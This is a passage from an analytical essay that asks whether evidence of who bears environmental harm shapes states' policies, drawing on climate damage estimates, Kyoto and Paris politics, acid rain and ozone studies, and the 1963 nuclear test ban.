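| India | 2.27 | 2.66 | 4.93 |
| Africa | 0.39 | 3.52 | 3.91 |
| Western Europe | 1.91 | 0.92 | 2.83 |
| United States | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| China | 0.52 | −0.30 | 0.22 |
| Canada and similar rich countries | 0.94 | −1.33 | −0.39 |
| Russia | 0.99 | −1.64 | −0.65 |

Most of Africa's loss came from disease. Russia gained from better harvests, lower heating bills and more pleasant weather. The United States and China lost so little that neither had much selfish reason to pay for a treaty.

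The evidence behind the Russian gain was thin. For farming, Nordhaus and Boyer took an estimate for Canada and scaled it to the size of Russian agriculture. For outdoor leisure, they took a pattern from diaries that Americans had kept in 1981 and applied it to Russian temperatures. The diaries suggested that people would gain more from extra camping than they would lose from less skiing. Nordhaus and Boyer warned that estimates of the impacts were still highly speculative.

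The catastrophe column is based on even less evidence. Nordhaus had asked experts how likely it was that warming would permanently cost the world a quarter of its income, about as much as the Great Depression did. Their average answer for 3°C of warming by 2090 was 0.6 percent. He and Boyer doubled this to 1.2 percent because of new research on ocean currents. They also assumed that a catastrophe would cost India and Europe twice as large a share of income as the United States, and Russia one and a half times as large a share. Almost the entire American loss in the table comes from these assumptions. A probability of just over 2 percent would have turned Russia's gain into a loss.

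Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan criticised this treatment of catastrophes in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a reply to Sunstein. They objected that it turns very large, uncertain losses into small, certain ones. They added that a disaster in one region would spill over into others, so nobody can easily divide the damage among countries in advance. In their view, the United States might have much more reason to limit emissions than the usual figures suggest.

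Magraw goes further and argues that some possible effects, such as a major shift in ocean currents, would seriously harm all countries, "overcoming any meaningful distinction between winners and losers." Every region does lose in the table's catastrophe column, which fits his argument, but Nordhaus and Boyer assumed those losses. When Magraw helped organise a 1990 conference in Malta on who would win and lose from climate change, he found that parts of the American government disliked the topic.

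If states respond to harm that nobody can escape, the risk of such a catastrophe should be the most persuasive part of climate research, but it is also among the least certain. Scientists could not tell governments how much warming would trigger one, and Magraw concedes that the uncertainties gave reluctant governments reasons or excuses for delay.

### Comparing warm years with cool ones

Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, compared each of 166 countries with itself over the years 1960 to 2010 to see whether its economy grew faster or slower than usual when the year was hotter than usual. They adjusted statistically for worldwide shocks, each country's own trend and lasting differences between countries.

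Economic growth peaked at an average annual temperature of 13°C. A warm year raised growth in countries colder than this and lowered it in hotter ones. In Nordhaus and Boyer's population-weighted figures, Russia averaged about 3°C, the United States and China between 13 and 14°C, and India almost 26°C. Further warming would therefore move Russia towards the peak and the other three away from it.

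Burke and his co-authors projected that unchecked warming would leave 77 percent of countries poorer in 2100 than they would have been without it, and world output 23 percent lower. *How climate change will affect world economies*, a summary on the blog Kottke.org, lists their projections for individual countries, including income gains of 419 percent for Russia, 247 percent for Canada and 516 percent for Finland, and a loss of 36 percent for the United States. ProPublica's *The Big Thaw* gives their figure for India as a loss of nearly 92 percent.

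Such numbers come from compounding. If warming adds 2 percentage points to an economy's growth rate every year for 85 years, the economy ends up more than five times as large as it would have been. But if a warm year raises output only for that year, decades of warming add at most a few percent. The choice between these assumptions affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation, and past data do not show which is right. *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) compared 800 versions of the model and found that many predicted about equally well. Among the best versions in which temperature changes the growth rate, the range for world output in 2100 ran from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent. Versions in which it changes only the level of output centred on losses of 1 to 3 percent.

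Burke and colleagues acknowledged much of the uncertainty. In their main model, there was a 29 percent chance that warming would raise world output. When they let a hot year also affect later years, cold countries gained less and some rich, cold regions suffered large losses. The finding that some countries would gain was therefore one of the less certain parts of the result, though it received a lot of attention.

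They also looked for signs that countries adapt to heat. The relationship between temperature and growth was nearly the same before and after 1990, and rich countries responded much like poor ones at similar temperatures. Posner and Sunstein (2008), in *Global Warming and Social Justice*, had argued that rich countries were safer because they could adapt better, depended less on farming and mostly lay in cooler latitudes. Burke and his co-authors' results support the point about cooler latitudes more than the one about adaptation. Few rich countries are hot, however, so the data provide little evidence about how well wealth protects people in extreme heat.

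A different measure of warming puts Russia and Canada among the losers. Kahn, Mohaddes and colleagues measured how far temperatures departed from what each country was used to, and found that lasting departures in either direction slowed growth. The University of Cambridge's *Climate change to shrink economies of rich, poor, hot and cold countries* reports their estimate that, with no action on emissions, Canada would lose over 13 percent of its income by 2100 and Russia 9 percent. Cold countries are warming quickly, and on this view their farms, buildings and habits are suited to the colder climate they had before.

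### The harm from one more tonne

A government deciding whether to cut emissions today needs to know the social cost of carbon, not just its losses in 2100. This cost is the value today of all the future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Katharine Ricke and colleagues divided it among countries in *Country-level social cost of carbon* (2018). They estimated the global cost at $417 a tonne, with a two-thirds chance that it lay between $177 and $805.

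A country's share of this cost corresponds to s·h in the earlier model, the harm a state does to itself through its own activity. A government that cared only about its own people would make every emissions cut that cost less than its share per tonne. The next table compares Ricke and her co-authors' estimates with the projections for 2100.

| Country | Burke and colleagues: change in income | Kahn and colleagues: change in income | Ricke and colleagues: own harm per tonne |
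|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | +419% | −9% | Below zero |
| Canada | +247% | −13% | Below zero |
| United States | −36% | −10.5% | $48 |
| China | About −40% | About −4% | $24 |
| India | −92% | −10% | $86 |

India bears about a fifth of the world's cost, the United States about a ninth and China about a seventeenth. An earlier conference abstract by the team, *Deep uncertainty and broad heterogeneity in country-level social cost of carbon*, estimated country-level costs from −$11 to $86 and put the highest of them between $50 and $158. The size of the harm was highly uncertain, but the countries' relative positions were much less so.

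That steadiness has limits, because the team relied on the kind of statistical relationship that Burke and his colleagues had estimated, and an error in it would affect every version of the calculation. The gains of cold countries may also be temporary. Physics World's *US, India and Saudi Arabia could be biggest climate losers* notes that continued warming would probably make their costs positive too.

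UC San Diego's *New Research Forecasts U.S. Among Top Nations to Suffer Economic Damage* presented the study's finding about which countries would be harmed as a surprise. Much of the earlier research had stressed that rich countries benefit from fossil fuels while developing countries suffer the damage, but this study ranked the United States among the three countries with the most to lose. That is partly because the US economy is so large that a moderate percentage loss can exceed, in dollars, the loss of a small country's entire economy.

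### Fewer winners

A country with a bad harvest can import food from countries with good ones. The past weather shocks in these statistics were mostly local, so trade softened them. Warming affects all countries at once and may leave fewer of them with anything to spare. Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025) tried to account for this in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* by adding weather in the rest of the world to three existing models.

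The median projected loss rose in all three models, according to a summary by the sustainable-finance library Altiorem. The loss by 2100 under very high emissions, compared with low emissions, went from 28 to 86 percent in the model by Burke and his co-authors, from 4 to 19 percent in the one by Kahn and his co-authors, and from 11 to 40 percent in the one by Kotz and colleagues. Most countries were projected to lose more than before, including the United States, China, India and those in Europe. Neal has said cold countries such as Russia and Canada cannot count on gaining, because they too depend on global supply chains.

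The argument about trade is persuasive, but the numbers are much less so. An economy 86 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been is far outside anything in the data. One of the three models also comes from a paper that was retracted in December 2025. In that paper, published in *Nature* in 2024, Kotz, Levermann and Wenz projected that the world was already committed to a 19 percent fall in income by mid-century. Critics found that leaving out Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 from 62 to 23 percent. They also showed that the paper had understated its uncertainty. Kotz and his colleagues retracted it because, they said, the changes were too large for a correction. Their revised figure for mid-century was still 17 percent, but with a much wider range.

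Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig studied how the world economy changed after years when the whole planet was unusually warm, rather than studying the effects of local weather. Such years can be caused by El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They estimate that a lasting rise of 1°C reduces world output by more than 20 percent in the long run, and they put the social cost of carbon above $1,200 a tonne. The United States alone bears roughly $200 of that, which is more than many ways of cutting emissions cost. If they are right, large economies would gain from making those cuts even if nobody else did. Climate change would then resemble ozone depletion, where the United States could expect to gain by acting alone.

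The Economist's *Climate change presents major challenges in calculating its true costs* describes the weaknesses of using natural swings in global temperature to estimate the economic losses from warming. These swings are usually around a tenth of a degree, while warming will probably bring two or three degrees. The data start only in 1960, so there are few observations, and El Niño happened to coincide with the Latin American debt crisis of the 1980s and the Asian financial crisis of the 1990s. The method may therefore attribute to heat some losses that these crises caused.

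Estimates of who would lose from climate change have still shifted in a fairly clear direction. In 2000, some respected economists expected the United States, China and Russia to lose little or even gain, but some now expect large losses almost everywhere. Since governments had both kinds of estimate at different times, their conduct offers some evidence of whether the estimates influenced them.

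### Russia and the price of a signature

Russian leaders have spoken openly about the advantages of a warmer climate. In 2003 President Vladimir Putin told a conference in Moscow that two or three degrees of warming might not be bad for a northern country, since people would spend less on fur coats and harvest more grain. He was at least partly joking, but the national adaptation plan his government published in January 2020 called for using the benefits of warming as well as limiting the damage. Those benefits included lower heating costs, more land for crops and easier shipping through the Arctic.

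Yet Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2004, seemingly against its own expected interest. The treaty could take effect only once it included industrialised countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 emissions. The United States had produced 36 percent and Russia 17 percent, so after the United States refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia.

The Kyoto Protocol required very little of Russia. Its target was to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third since then because Soviet industry had collapsed. Russia could also hope to sell its unused permits. In May 2004 the European Union, which badly wanted the treaty, agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. Putin said the trade deal would help the treaty's chances, and Russia ratified the treaty that November.

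Russia's behavior fits the earlier model of a state that expects to gain from the harm and joins only for payment. It could ask for more because of the Kyoto Protocol's rule for entering into force. Other states could get Russia to join without persuading it that warming would harm the country.

Evidence of harm to Russia has since grown, and its policy has changed a little. In 2020 a fuel tank in the Arctic city of Norilsk collapsed, and its owner blamed thawing permafrost. After enormous forest fires the following summer, Putin announced a goal of carbon neutrality by 2060. But Russia's target for 2030 was to limit emissions to 70 percent of their 1990 level. Its actual emissions, after subtracting what its forests absorb, were already around half that level, so it could emit more and still meet the target.

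### The most vulnerable countries

Small island states could disappear, and they have acted accordingly. They formed an alliance in 1990, before there was a climate treaty. Fiji was the first country to ratify both Kyoto and the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which almost all countries set their own targets. The islands also pushed for the Paris text to include the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Vanuatu led the campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2025 that states have legal duties to protect the climate and may owe compensation if they breach them.

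The island states' conduct supports the idea that harm shapes what a state wants, but it is little evidence that harm leads a state to cut its emissions. The islands emit so little that stopping would not protect them. Tuvalu, which could lose everything to climate change, therefore has plenty of reason to demand action from others but little selfish reason to cut its own emissions. Evidence of the harm to Tuvalu influenced the large emitters only through sympathy and legal pressure.

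India is a harder case for the claim that states respond to their own harm. Most of these estimates rank it as the biggest loser or close to it, and it is a large emitter. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Worsened Global Inequality, Study Finds* reports an estimate that warming had already made India's income per person about 30 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. India nevertheless refused binding limits under Kyoto. At the Glasgow climate conference in 2021, it pledged to reach net zero emissions by 2070, two decades later than most rich countries. At the end of the conference, India and China insisted on changing a promise to "phase out" coal power to one to "phase down."

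If each tonne of emissions really does $86 of harm to India, the country should make many cuts without waiting for others. One reason it might not is that most of the damage lies in the future, when Indians expect to be richer, while the cost of cutting falls on people who are poor now. Orszag and Dinan give India's income per person as $820 a year, against nearly $45,000 in the United States. A government under pressure to supply electricity this year may reasonably give less weight to losses in 2080 than economists do when they calculate the harm.

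India also had a bargaining position to protect. It had produced about 2 percent of countries' carbon dioxide emissions between 1850 and 2002, compared with 29 percent for the United States. Magraw describes how developing countries refused to accept binding targets until industrialised ones had shown that they would reduce their own emissions. By cutting early, India would have given up its best argument for receiving money and technology. The more it stood to lose from climate change, the more it needed other countries to act, and four-fifths of the benefit of its own cuts would still go to them.

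India has since built solar and wind power quickly. By 2025 half of its generating capacity was non-fossil, five years ahead of its target. Cheap solar panels explain this at least as well as fear of heat does.

China is nearly the reverse case. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lose only 0.22 percent of output, and it too refused limits under Kyoto, as one would predict. Estimates of its losses later rose, and in 2020 it set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2060. In 2025 it promised for the first time to reduce its total emissions, by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. This is what one would expect from a government responding to its own harm, but by then China had become the world's largest maker of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which gave it a commercial reason to want the same policies.

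### Countries that acted although they might gain

Europe allows a more direct test, because economists changed their minds about how much climate change would hurt it. In Nordhaus and Boyer's study, it was the most vulnerable rich region, mainly because a change in ocean currents could make it much colder. European governments' conduct was consistent with that estimate, since they were Kyoto's main supporters. Orszag and Dinan noted that Europe had both large expected losses and enough money to do something about them.

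Burke and his colleagues then suggested that Europe could benefit from warming, and Ricke and her colleagues found net gains for its northern countries. If European governments had followed these estimates, some should have lost interest in cutting emissions. Instead, the European Union raised its 2030 goal from a 40 percent cut in emissions to 55 percent, and in December 2025 its governments and parliament agreed on 90 percent by 2040, part of which they can meet by buying credits abroad. Finland, one of the biggest winners in Burke's projections, had introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990 and later made carbon neutrality by 2035 a legal target.

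The theory may still explain some of Europe's climate policy. Southern Europe is hot enough to lose on any of these estimates, and European officials may not have believed the forecasts of gains, or may have worried more about catastrophes that the forecasts left out. But it is hard to believe that Finland adopted one of the world's most ambitious targets because it feared for its own economy. Ricke and her co-authors noted the mismatch themselves, according to Physics World. They named northern Europe and Canada as leaders on climate policy despite their possible gains, and the United States and India as laggards despite their high costs, and concluded that other strategic and ethical considerations must matter.

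Canada fits that description less well than northern Europe. It left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011 after missing its target by a wide margin. It introduced a national carbon price in 2019 and stopped charging consumers in 2025. Its policy has gone back and forth with elections, and no change in the estimates of harm to Canada explains the timing.

### The American refusal of Kyoto

The United States' rejection of Kyoto in 2001 looks like the best example of a state following its expected interest. Its expected damage from warming was small, and Posner and Sunstein estimate that it would have borne at least half of the treaty's total cost. The treaty didn't limit developing countries' emissions, so it would have slowed warming only slightly even if the United States had taken part. Posner and Sunstein add that the United States could lose even from a much better agreement. A worldwide carbon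 tax of $70 a tonne might be best for the world, while one of $30 or even $10 might be better for the United States.

Sunstein contrasts this with the ozone treaty, whose expected benefits to Americans were many times its costs. In a letter to senators in March 2001, President George W. Bush gave "serious harm to the U.S. economy" as a reason for opposing Kyoto. He also cited a 95–0 Senate vote, but Magraw points out that the Senate never voted on Kyoto itself, because neither President Bill Clinton nor Bush submitted it. The 95–0 vote was on a resolution in July 1997, five months before the treaty existed. The resolution opposed any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

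Magraw worked for the government during most of this period, and he doubts that any cost-benefit analysis played a strong role. By his account, the administration and Congress that dealt with Kyoto were hostile to regulation and international law and had close ties to the oil and coal industries. At a White House ceremony in 2001, one of Magraw's staff asked Bush why he would not sign. Three people who were there gave Magraw slightly different versions of the answer, but all agreed that Bush said it wouldn't be "cool."

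One joke at a ceremony is weak evidence, but Magraw's account does show that the numbers were consistent with the decision. Several other motives could also have produced it. One way to separate these explanations is to look at what the United States did when estimates of its own harm went up.

### Whose damage should a government count?

American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, so they need an official value for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Successive administrations have disagreed about whether to count the damage to the whole world or only to the United States. The table shows their main figures for a tonne emitted in 2020.

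| Administration | Damage counted | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | World | 42 |
| Trump, from 2017 | United States | 1 to 7 |
| Biden, 2021 | World | 51 |
| Biden, 2023 (EPA) | World | 190 |
| Trump, 2025 | None, unless the law requires it | — |

Biden's figure for 2021 is Obama's adjusted for inflation. The range under Trump reflects two discount rates, 3 percent a year for the higher figure and 7 percent for the lower.

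The purely self-interested state in the earlier model counts only domestic damage, which can leave states in a prisoner's dilemma. A state that counts damage to the whole world acts as if a good treaty already existed. If it acts alone, it helps other states at its own expense, but it benefits if they follow, as American officials who favoured the global figure hoped they would.

Ricke and her co-authors' results complicate this dispute. Inside Climate News' *Climate Change Will Cost U.S. More in Economic Damage Than Any Other* reports Ricke as saying that their estimate for the United States alone was close to what the Obama administration had used for the entire world. A U.S. government that accepted their estimate could have counted only domestic damage and kept nearly the same policy.

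The estimated harm to the United States rose from $7 to $48 because the estimate of the world's total damage had grown about eightfold, even though the American share had shrunk slightly. At the 3 percent discount rate, the Trump administration's $7 was about a seventh of the global figure in the same dollars, while Ricke and her co-authors gave the United States about a ninth. This difference bears directly on whether the size of a harm or its distribution matters more. News headlines presented Americans as being among the main victims, although the increase came from the size of the total harm.

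### Did higher estimates move Washington?

American policy did become stricter for a time. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021, four years after Trump had announced its withdrawal, and in 2022 Congress approved very large subsidies for clean energy. EPA drew on newer research when it raised its estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide to $190. But the new estimate still counted harm to the whole world, and no Republican in either chamber voted for the subsidies. If evidence of harm to the United States had caused the change in policy, some Republicans would probably have supported it too.

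The government reversed course after Trump returned to office in January 2025, while estimates of American losses were higher than ever. He ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, which took effect in January 2026. That month he also announced that the United States would leave the 1992 climate convention that underlies Kyoto and Paris. Congress had already cut back many of the clean energy subsidies. In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger Americans' health and welfare, which had been the legal basis for limiting emissions from cars.

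Officials questioned the high estimates rather than accepting them and deciding to bear the harm. In July 2025 the Department of Energy published a report by five scientists and economists, chosen by the energy secretary, who concluded that warming might do less economic damage than commonly believed. Many climate scientists objected that the report misrepresented the research. The wide disagreement among economists made the report's position easier to defend, and the retraction later that year of the paper by Kotz and his co-authors probably made the opposing position harder to defend. Jervis's point about felt vulnerability applies here.

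EPA also argued that removing all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would make no material difference to the global climate by 2100, an argument that does not depend on doubting the high estimates. Any single polluter can reason this way when many share the blame. The effect on temperature would indeed be small, but even a small effect can be expensive for a very large economy. American road vehicles emit roughly 1.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At Ricke and her co-authors' $48 a tonne, each year's emissions do about $70 billion of future damage to the United States alone.

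## Was it the spread of the harm or the cost of preventing it that mattered?

Governments acted sooner and more firmly on ozone than on climate change, but the two problems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, vehicles, farms and factories in every country, and the owners of coal mines and oil fields would lose heavily if the world stopped using fossil fuels. Controlling CFCs also cost the United States very little compared with what it expected to gain. Any of these differences could explain the outcome even if no government cared who the victims were.

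Cases in which the harm and the cost vary separately are more informative. Political scientists and economists have looked for them by comparing many countries' responses to the same pollutant. The 1963 nuclear test ban may be another such case, because it prohibited some tests and allowed others. In laboratory games, researchers can change the harm and keep everything else the same.

### Sorting states by harm and cost

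In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta sorted countries by how much a pollutant damages them (their vulnerability) and by how much reducing it would cost relative to the size of their economies.

| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander | Pusher |
| High abatement cost | Dragger | Intermediate |

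They expected pushers to demand the strictest international rules and draggers the weakest, with bystanders and intermediates in between. Comparing pushers with draggers can't show whether harm or cost matters more, because the two groups differ in both. Harm should explain any difference between pushers and bystanders, who both face low costs, and cost should explain any difference between pushers and intermediates, who are both vulnerable.

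Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the grid on the ozone negotiations and on acid rain in Europe. *National Self-interest* (2002), their later summary, reports that the grid predicted most countries' positions on ozone but explained only the pushers' positions on acid rain. The other three groups were mostly passive about sulphur emissions in the 1980s and early 1990s.

In the acid rain case, bystanders could have cut their sulphur cheaply but did little, so low cost was not enough. Intermediates suffered a lot of damage and also did little, so vulnerability was not enough either. If the classification is right, states pushed for a treaty only when they were badly harmed and could stop the harm cheaply.

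However, the measurements were rough. For ozone, the measure of vulnerability relied on skin cancer rates, which have other causes, and there were too few countries to separate those causes statistically. For acid rain, the researchers had to use 1991 data on ecosystems to describe countries' vulnerability in 1985.

West Germany and the United States did not fit the grid's predictions for ozone well. The grid classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, but both supported large cuts by the end of the negotiations. The American mismatch may have arisen because the grid ranks countries against one another. A country with higher costs than most can still gain far more than it pays, as EPA thought the United States would. West Germany later decided to phase out CFCs, after its government had concluded that substitutes were nearly ready for almost every use, which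 suggests that falling costs had moved it to a different part of the grid.

The grid's predictions have been less accurate for climate change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that Rowlands (1995) estimated vulnerability from sea-level rise and effects on farming, along with abatement costs, and predicted whether each of 24 countries would push for an agreement, resist one or remain passive. He was right about 11. Guessing at random among the three responses would get about eight right.

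Interviews suggest that the spread of the harm and the cost of preventing it both mattered, along with other factors. Kawashima (1997) asked experts about climate policy in five rich countries. Those from the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan were concerned about the effects of warming, while the Americans stressed the cost of cutting emissions. But in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence about harm or cost, and Britain and Japan had also responded to international pressure.

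Some critics have proposed dropping vulnerability and explaining states' behaviour by cost alone. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta answer that a state with no damage to fear would have no reason to accept an expensive remedy. Their best example is West Germany's policy on acid rain, which changed in the early 1980s when Germans heard that their own forests were badly damaged. Removing sulphur had not become cheap, so this looks like a clear case of a government responding to news about its own harm. It also shows that the news need not be accurate, since many of the forests Germans expected to die survived. But the Greens' rise in the same years gave politicians another reason to act.

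### Sulphur that falls at home

Acid rain allows a more direct test because the share of a country's pollution that falls on its own territory varies widely. Belgium emitted 226,000 tons of sulphur in 1985, and about 19 percent of it fell on Belgium. Slightly more than a tenth fell on France and a similar amount on West Germany. If the harm a country does to itself guides its policy, it should cut emissions more when a larger share of its sulphur lands at home.

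In *A Tale of Two Collectives*, Murdoch and Sandler tested this using data on 26 European countries from 1980 to 1990. They assumed that a government cares about the pollution that reaches its own soil. If a fraction a of a country's emissions falls at home, cutting those emissions by q spares it a·q of pollution, and it also benefits from its neighbours' cuts. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993, so for the years after 1985 Murdoch and Sandler counted only cuts beyond that as voluntary.

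Countries that kept more of their own sulphur made larger voluntary cuts, although the relationship was only marginally significant. Countries also cut less when their neighbours' efforts had already reduced the pollution reaching them, which is consistent with free-riding. Richer and politically freer countries cut more.

The study cannot show that harm mattered more than cost. Murdoch and Sandler had no direct figures for abatement costs, so they used each country's reliance on coal and other solid fuels instead. Neither this measure nor the share of land covered by forest, which they used as a sign of potential damage, had a clear effect. They suspect both measures were too imprecise.

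They then applied the model to nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain but travel farther, so less of a country's pollution falls at home. The same countries found these emissions much harder to reduce. Their treaty, signed in Sofia in 1988, required only a return to 1987 levels by the end of 1994. This would be expected if states care about harm to themselves, but the two pollutants also come from different sources. In 1980, power plants produced 47 percent of the sulphur, while vehicles produced 54 percent of the nitrogen oxides. A government can regulate a few public utilities much more easily than millions of drivers, so the pollutant that did less harm at home was also harder to control.

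Another problem is that a treaty may record cuts that countries would have made anyway. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) notes that most countries that signed the Helsinki Protocol had already met its 30 percent target, or were well on their way, when they adopted it.

### Cuts before the ozone treaty took effect

Economists have made the same argument about CFCs. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, examined countries' cuts in the late 1980s, before the limits agreed in Montreal became binding. The cuts rose almost in proportion to national income, as their theory predicts when countries act in their own interest without an agreement. Political and civil freedoms also mattered. Latitude, the closest proxy in the analysis for exposure to ozone loss, was only marginally significant.

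In an earlier version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994), Sandler and Murdoch suggested that the treaty might be more symbolic than a real instance of cooperation. Sunstein cites their research to support his view that acting alone was worthwhile for some countries. If they are right, we can learn little from the ozone case about how evidence brings states to cooperate, because the states concerned did not need to cooperate.

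The weak result for latitude is hard to interpret, because the places that lose the most ozone are not those with the strongest sun. The polar regions' disproportionate loss of ozone also became evident only after the Montreal Protocol, according to the notes to *The interest-based explanation*, so governments preparing for the Montreal meeting could hardly have responded to it.

The main result is also in doubt. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, a reply with the same main title, found that many of the emission figures were estimates that overstated countries' cuts. The estimation method seems to have created the link with income, which disappeared when he used the figures that governments reported to the UN Environment Programme. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, defended their data as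 the information policymakers had at the time, and added that stockpiling by large producers could distort the UN figures. Their defence would help if governments had consulted those estimates, but it does not establish how much any country's emissions fell.

CFC production had been growing shortly before the treaty. Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, calculate that world output of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 percent a year from 1974 to 1982, then rose by 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987. The treaty measured cuts from 1986 levels, so anyone expecting it had a reason to produce more beforehand to get a larger allowance. The paper finds signs of this, although it could compare only the United States with all other producers combined. This does not directly contradict Murdoch and Sandler,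 because production could still have fallen after 1987, but it suggests that some producers saw the coming cuts as a burden to minimise.

*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* reaches the opposite conclusion from Murdoch and Sandler. It projects what countries would have emitted if they had continued to manage CFCs separately, as they did before the Montreal Protocol, and compares this with the emissions the treaty allowed. The difference implies that the treaty had an effect, so it would be rash, on the present evidence, to treat it as a formality.

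### Winners and losers inside a country

All these studies treat a country as a single decision-maker. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that this misses the main conflict over climate policy, which is between groups within each country. If fear of free-riding held governments back, they would wait for others to commit and respond when others defected. Instead, governments have adopted climate policies with or without a treaty that restrains free-riders, and have abandoned them when domestic opponents won.

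National costs and benefits may not decide policy. Suppose a measure would save 100 million people $20 each and cost the owners of one industry $1 billion. The total benefit would be twice the cost, but few people would campaign for $20, while the owners would fight hard to keep $1 billion. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a comment on an article by Sunstein about American and Chinese incentives, makes the same objection to his reliance on national totals. A carbon tax that replaced other taxes might not harm the economy, but the industries that would pay most could still block it.

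In *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (2021), Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale describe a conflict between people who own assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and people who own assets that it threatens, such as coastal houses and fisheries. As warming and climate policy change the value of these assets, each side fights to preserve its livelihood, and government policy depends on which side is stronger.

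The domestic explanation also fits the ozone treaty. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the treaty, as did the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation. International rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new markets for more profitable chemicals. A company that would have lost everything by giving up CFCs might have interpreted the same science very differently.

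Aklin and Mildenberger's evidence against free-riding is weaker than it first appears. As Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg objected in a published comment, a state in a prisoner's dilemma holds back whatever others do, so the theory does not predict that it will respond to them. Free-riding between countries and conflict within them can also operate together, because a government may find it easier to give in to an industry when most of the benefit of resisting would go to foreigners.

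If the domestic explanation is right, evidence about who bears a harm can still change policy, but only if it shows harm to groups with influence. A finding that warming threatens the owners of beachfront property, or their insurers, might change policy more than a higher estimate of national losses would. Whether a harm reaches every state would matter much less, because within each state it may fall on people the government can ignore.

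Recognising a victim does not always lead to prevention. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* describes a hypothetical case in which Bangladesh could obtain a court order forcing the United States to cut its emissions. Bangladesh might prefer to trade this right for money to spend on flood defences and development, which could reduce its risk in the near term more than even strict emission limits would.

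### The nuclear test ban

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 seems to separate nuclear weapons tests by who suffers from them. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to give up the tests whose fallout spread around the world, which were those in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory.

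People had known about this spread for years. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Scientists then found that strontium-90, a product of the explosions, was passing from grass into milk and then into children's bones. Much of the fallout landed in the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where most Americans, Soviet citizens and Britons lived. When President John F. Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with leukaemia and said that even one such death should concern everyone.

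The harm from fallout was real but modest. The UN later estimated that the average person's exposure peaked in 1963 at around 5 percent of natural background radiation. The governments that banned tests with worldwide fallout also kept building arsenals that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is therefore perhaps the best historical case for the strong claim that the spread of a harm matters more than its size.

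But tests in the atmosphere were also easier to detect than tests underground. Aircraft could collect their debris far from the site, while the tremor from an underground test could be mistaken for a small earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect suspicious events on Soviet territory, and by early 1963 it had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, but the Soviet Union offered three. In August 1962 the Americans and British had proposed both a complete ban with inspections and a partial ban without them. This suggests that they would have given up underground tests too if they could have checked that the Soviet Union had done the same, although they may have proposed the complete ban expecting the Soviet Union to reject it.

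The treaty's text doesn't settle the matter. The rule against debris crossing a border looks like a rule about harm to other countries, but escaping debris would also reveal the test to them. Tests in distant space would have caused little fallout and been hard to detect, yet the three governments banned them anyway. Within days of the treaty's taking effect, the United States launched its first satellites to watch for them.

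Another rival explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union had little to give up. They had just completed large series of atmospheric tests, and each went on to conduct hundreds underground. France and China were still developing their weapons and would have had to give up much more, so they refused to sign the treaty. China continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980, over its own territory in Xinjiang, even though its own people were the nearest victims. France ended its atmospheric tests in the Pacific in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, but by then it was ready to test underground.

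Fallout probably does more to explain why the American, British and Soviet governments wanted to stop atmospheric tests than why they reached agreement in 1963. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a ban on atmospheric tests that required no inspections, and gave fallout as a reason. Khrushchev, who had just resumed testing, declined. He accepted a similar ban two years later, after the Cuban missile crisis, although scientists' view of who suffered from fallout had hardly changed.

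Verification was not the only obstacle to banning underground tests. Scientists became much better at detecting them, but governments did not conclude a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has still not taken effect. States that valued the tests had reason to keep testing even as cheating became harder. The 1963 treaty banned the tests that spread harm most widely, and these were also easy to monitor and could be replaced by underground testing, so we can't credit the treaty's success to any one of these factors.

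### Games with a shared loss

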